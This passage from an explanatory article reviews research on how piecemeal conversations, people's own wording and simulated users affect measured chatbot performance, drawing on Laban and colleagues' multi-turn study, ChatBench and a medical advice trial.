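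| Model | All pieces in one list | One piece at a time |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13b | 86.5% | 50.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8b | 91.6% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 94.5% | 57.9% |
| o3 | 98.1% | 64.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.1% | 64.5% |
| Average of 15 models | 95.1% | 61% |

Rewording lowered scores by about 5% on average, and by less in most of the stronger models. Spreading the same facts over a conversation lowered them by 39%. This is the best evidence in these studies that the two problems are different, and that a model can be barely affected by one and still do much worse because of the other. Rewording did have larger effects in some cases. GPT-4.1's score on code, for example, fell from 96.6 to 88.7 when it got the facts as a list.

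Results also became less predictable. For each request, Laban and colleagues measured the gap between a good run and a bad one (the 90th and 10th percentiles of the ten scores). The gap more than doubled in the piecemeal conversations, to about 50 points, while the score in a good run fell by only 16%. So the models could usually still do the task, but whether they succeeded depended on how the conversation went. When the researchers minimized the randomness in two models' word choices, the gap was still around 30 points or more.

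Laban and colleagues attribute much of the drop in performance to early answers. Models tended to propose a full solution before they had the facts, fill the gaps with assumptions and then rely too much on what they had written. An experiment on four of the tasks supports this explanation. GPT-4o scored 93.0 on the original requests, 90.9 on the lists and 59.1 when the pieces arrived one at a time. When the simulated user repeated every piece in a last message, the score rose to 76.6. That message contained all the information in the list, so the remaining 14-point gap from the list score must come from what was already in the conversation. A user whose conversation has gone wrong in this way would probably do better to start a new chat and put everything into one message.

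The design makes the task harder for the models in some ways and easier in others. People often give several facts at once, and Laban and colleagues concede that revealing one at a time can seem "unrealistic and adversarial". But in a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting a request into just two pieces made the models unreliable. The simulated user's task was only to reveal facts, whereas a real person might also object to mistakes. But it always supplied everything the model needed eventually, unless the model had already answered correctly. Any correct attempt counted as success, so the models had several chances in a conversation and only one with a complete prompt.

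### Exam questions in people's own words

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) tested wording by asking people to get a chatbot's help with multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of academic knowledge. Participants could write to it however they liked and earned a small bonus for each correct answer. The 396 questions covered mathematics at three levels, physics and moral judgment. The chatbot was either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8b, and participants weren't told which.

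For comparison, the researchers asked each model every question 50 times without a user. When they forced the model to reply with a single letter, as many benchmarks do, its accuracy differed from that of people using it by 21 points on average. When the model could answer freely, the difference was 10 points. About half of the 21-point gap therefore came from the reply format, which is unrelated to how people write.

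Adding a user also changed the comparison between the models. GPT-4o led Llama by 25 points when both answered freely without a user. The lead shrank to nine points among people who went straight to the chatbot, and to five among people who had first tried the question themselves. People lost some of GPT-4o's advantage by asking incomplete questions, but they also caught some of Llama's errors. People were less accurate with GPT-4o than the model was alone on 57% of questions and more accurate on 15%. With Llama, they were less accurate on 39% and more accurate on 44%.

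Much of the difference arose because people asked something else. Only 34% of conversations followed the pattern that a benchmark assumes, in which the user more or less copies the question, the model answers and the user submits that answer. (GPT-4o classified the conversations, so the percentage is approximate.)

Chang and colleagues examined conversations in which a user got a question wrong even though the model had answered it correctly in all 50 trials. They found over 300 such conversations with GPT-4o, which gave the correct answer in 36%, a wrong answer in 21% and no clear answer in 43%. In 69% of the conversations, the user's first real question was not a close rephrasing of the original. Often it was related but ambiguous because it left out something essential, such as a number in a mathematics problem.

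One question in the study asks which of the numbers 458, 463, 547 and 559 is not 500 when rounded to the nearest hundred. If a person leaves out the four options, the question has infinitely many correct answers, and the prompt doesn't contain the information needed to identify 559 as the one they need. As in the medical trial, some of the apparent sensitivity to wording is due to missing information.

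In the other 31% of those conversations, the user stayed close to the original question. Only these conversations might show an effect of wording alone, and in some of them the model will have been right and the user will have ignored it. The study also selected these conversations because they ended badly, so the 31% doesn't measure how often a close rephrasing leads to a wrong answer.

ChatBench was also artificial in some ways. Its participants worked from a neatly written question, which could make their prompts more complete than those of people with their own questions, who have no text to copy. They also had little personal stake in the answer, which could make their prompts briefer than everyday ones.

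### What chat logs can show

Public collections of conversations, such as WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, come closer to everyday use because nobody told the users what to ask. Chang and colleagues point out that these logs don't record what the user wanted or whether the answer was right, which makes them hard to compare with benchmarks. Without a record of what users wanted, the logs also can't show on their own how often people choose each wording of the same request.

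Incomplete requests are common in public chat logs. Herlihy and colleagues found minor and severe gaps equally often in such logs, according to Laban and colleagues. Most rewording benchmarks use complete requests, so they cover only some of the requests that models have to handle.

Rephrased requests are an unreliable measure of failure, because people also rephrase after a good answer. They may want a shorter version or wonder whether the model will contradict itself, or the answer may have made them think of a better question. One participant in the medical trial apparently held back information on purpose to test the model's suggestions. Counting rephrased requests would also miss some failures, because people who believe a wrong answer have no reason to ask again.

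Suppose a log contains 1,000 conversations, and the model's first answer was wrong in 100 of them. If users rephrase after 20% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, the log will contain 20 rephrasings after wrong answers and 45 after right ones. Fewer than a third of the rephrasings would then follow a wrong answer, and users would not rephrase after 80 of the 100 wrong answers. These rates are invented, but the participants had trouble telling good medical suggestions from bad ones, which is a reason to think that many wrong answers go unchallenged.

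Even when a user rephrases a message after a bad answer and then gets a good one, the new wording may not be the cause. The second message often adds a fact, and the model can also use the earlier exchange. A fairer test would use only pairs of messages that contain the same information and give each message to the model several times, each time in a new conversation. This test would still leave out users who gave up after the first reply.

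### Language models in place of users

Recruiting people is expensive, so researchers increasingly have a language model play the user. Laban and colleagues report that their simulations cost about $5,000, or 2.5 cents per conversation. Bean and colleagues paid their participants £2.25 each, or about £1.20 per response, before other costs.

A simulated user needs a role, some private information and rules for revealing it. Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play a patient with no medical knowledge. They gave it the scenario and told it to describe the symptoms briefly in everyday language, without inventing any, until it could answer the same two questions as the participants. They ran ten conversations for each scenario and model.

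The simulated patients named a relevant condition too often, in 60.7% of cases, compared with under 34.5% for people using the same models. They chose the right course of action in 57.3% of cases. Their choices also varied too little compared with those of real participants. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did.

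Simulated patients' scores also did not reliably predict which scenarios people would find hard. For the course of action, people scored about two to three points higher on scenarios where simulated patients scored ten points higher. For conditions, there was no relationship. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model, so a moderate relationship remains possible, but nobody could have used the simulation to forecast the trial's result.

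Model scores on medical exam questions did not predict participants' results any better. Bean and colleagues picked 236 questions from the MedQA benchmark about the same conditions as the scenarios. The models scored higher on these questions than participants did on the scenarios in 56 of 60 comparisons, and the two sets of scores were largely unrelated. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded.

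ChatBench provides a more detailed comparison because Chang and colleagues could train a simulated user on real conversations. They trained it on conversations about 237 questions and tested it on other questions. The table shows the correlation, across questions, between each method's accuracy and that of real people.

| Method | With GPT-4o | With Llama 3.1 8b |
|---|---|---|
| No user: the model answers the benchmark question freely | 0.49 | 0.61 |
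| Simulated user from earlier research (IQA-EVAL) | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Chang and colleagues' simulated user, before training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| The same simulated user, after training | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Before training, tests with the simulated user predicted people's results less accurately than tests with no user. The simulated user rarely made the mistakes people make, so the chatbots looked better than they were in practice. Training made the predictions much more accurate, although with Llama the improvement over tests with no user was only 0.04. Training and testing used the same two chatbots and questions from the same subjects. It is unknown whether the simulated user would behave like a person with a newer chatbot or with a request for a recipe.

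Simulated users can make a model look worse than it is, as well as better. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, with both simulated users and people in the United States. On tasks where the agents never succeeded with simulated users, they succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where they succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, they succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. Chance may explain some of this pattern. If each task's difficulty was judged from only a few simulated runs, bad luck will have made some tasks look impossible, and good luck will have made others look easier than they are. But the paper's general conclusion that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for people is consistent with the medical trial.

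Research outside chat may help explain why. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) found that simulated people often behaved in idealised ways and applied security rules too eagerly. Real people tend to disclose more when they have explicit control over their data, but some simulations disclosed less. According to the paper, such simulations are good enough to suggest what might go wrong, but not to estimate how often it will.

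Laban and colleagues present their simulated user as a tool for studying models, not people. They studied what happens when the same facts arrive in a different order and at a different pace, which mainly requires the simulated user to deliver the facts accurately. Fewer than 5% of the several hundred conversations they inspected contained errors by the simulated user or the scoring software. Measuring how many patients forget to mention that a headache came on suddenly would require human participants, preferably patients.

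### Whether newer models would do better

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so their trial can't show how people fare with the models of 2026. According to CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, OpenAI has phased out the model in the trial, and a company spokesperson, citing internal data, said that its successors are significantly better at health questions. The newest models in Laban and colleagues' experiment date from 2025, and ChatBench used models from 2024.

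No randomised trial seems to have repeated the comparison with newer models yet. A general practitioner who worked on the trial argues in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer versions in patient triage suggest the same problems. The results of such studies are mixed, however. Brown (2025), in *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, gave GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten simulated cases, and both recognised all five emergencies. But ten cases are very few, and no members of the public took part. In the trial, GPT-4o did far better without a participant than with one.

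In a study at a Boston clinic, a Google chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients while doctors watched every conversation. The doctors never had to stop one on preset safety grounds, although they corrected or added to as many as six (Live Well News, *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients*, 2026). Patients talked to the chatbot up to five days before an appointment, and its suggestions included the eventual diagnosis in more than half of cases (Hits Radio, *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*).

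These patients described their own complaints, which removes one of the main doubts about the Oxford trial. Ethan Goh of Stanford University told CNA that people may write differently about made-up scenarios than about their own health. But the Boston study had no comparison group, and the patients were about to see a doctor, so they didn't have to work out alone which of the chatbot's suggestions were good.
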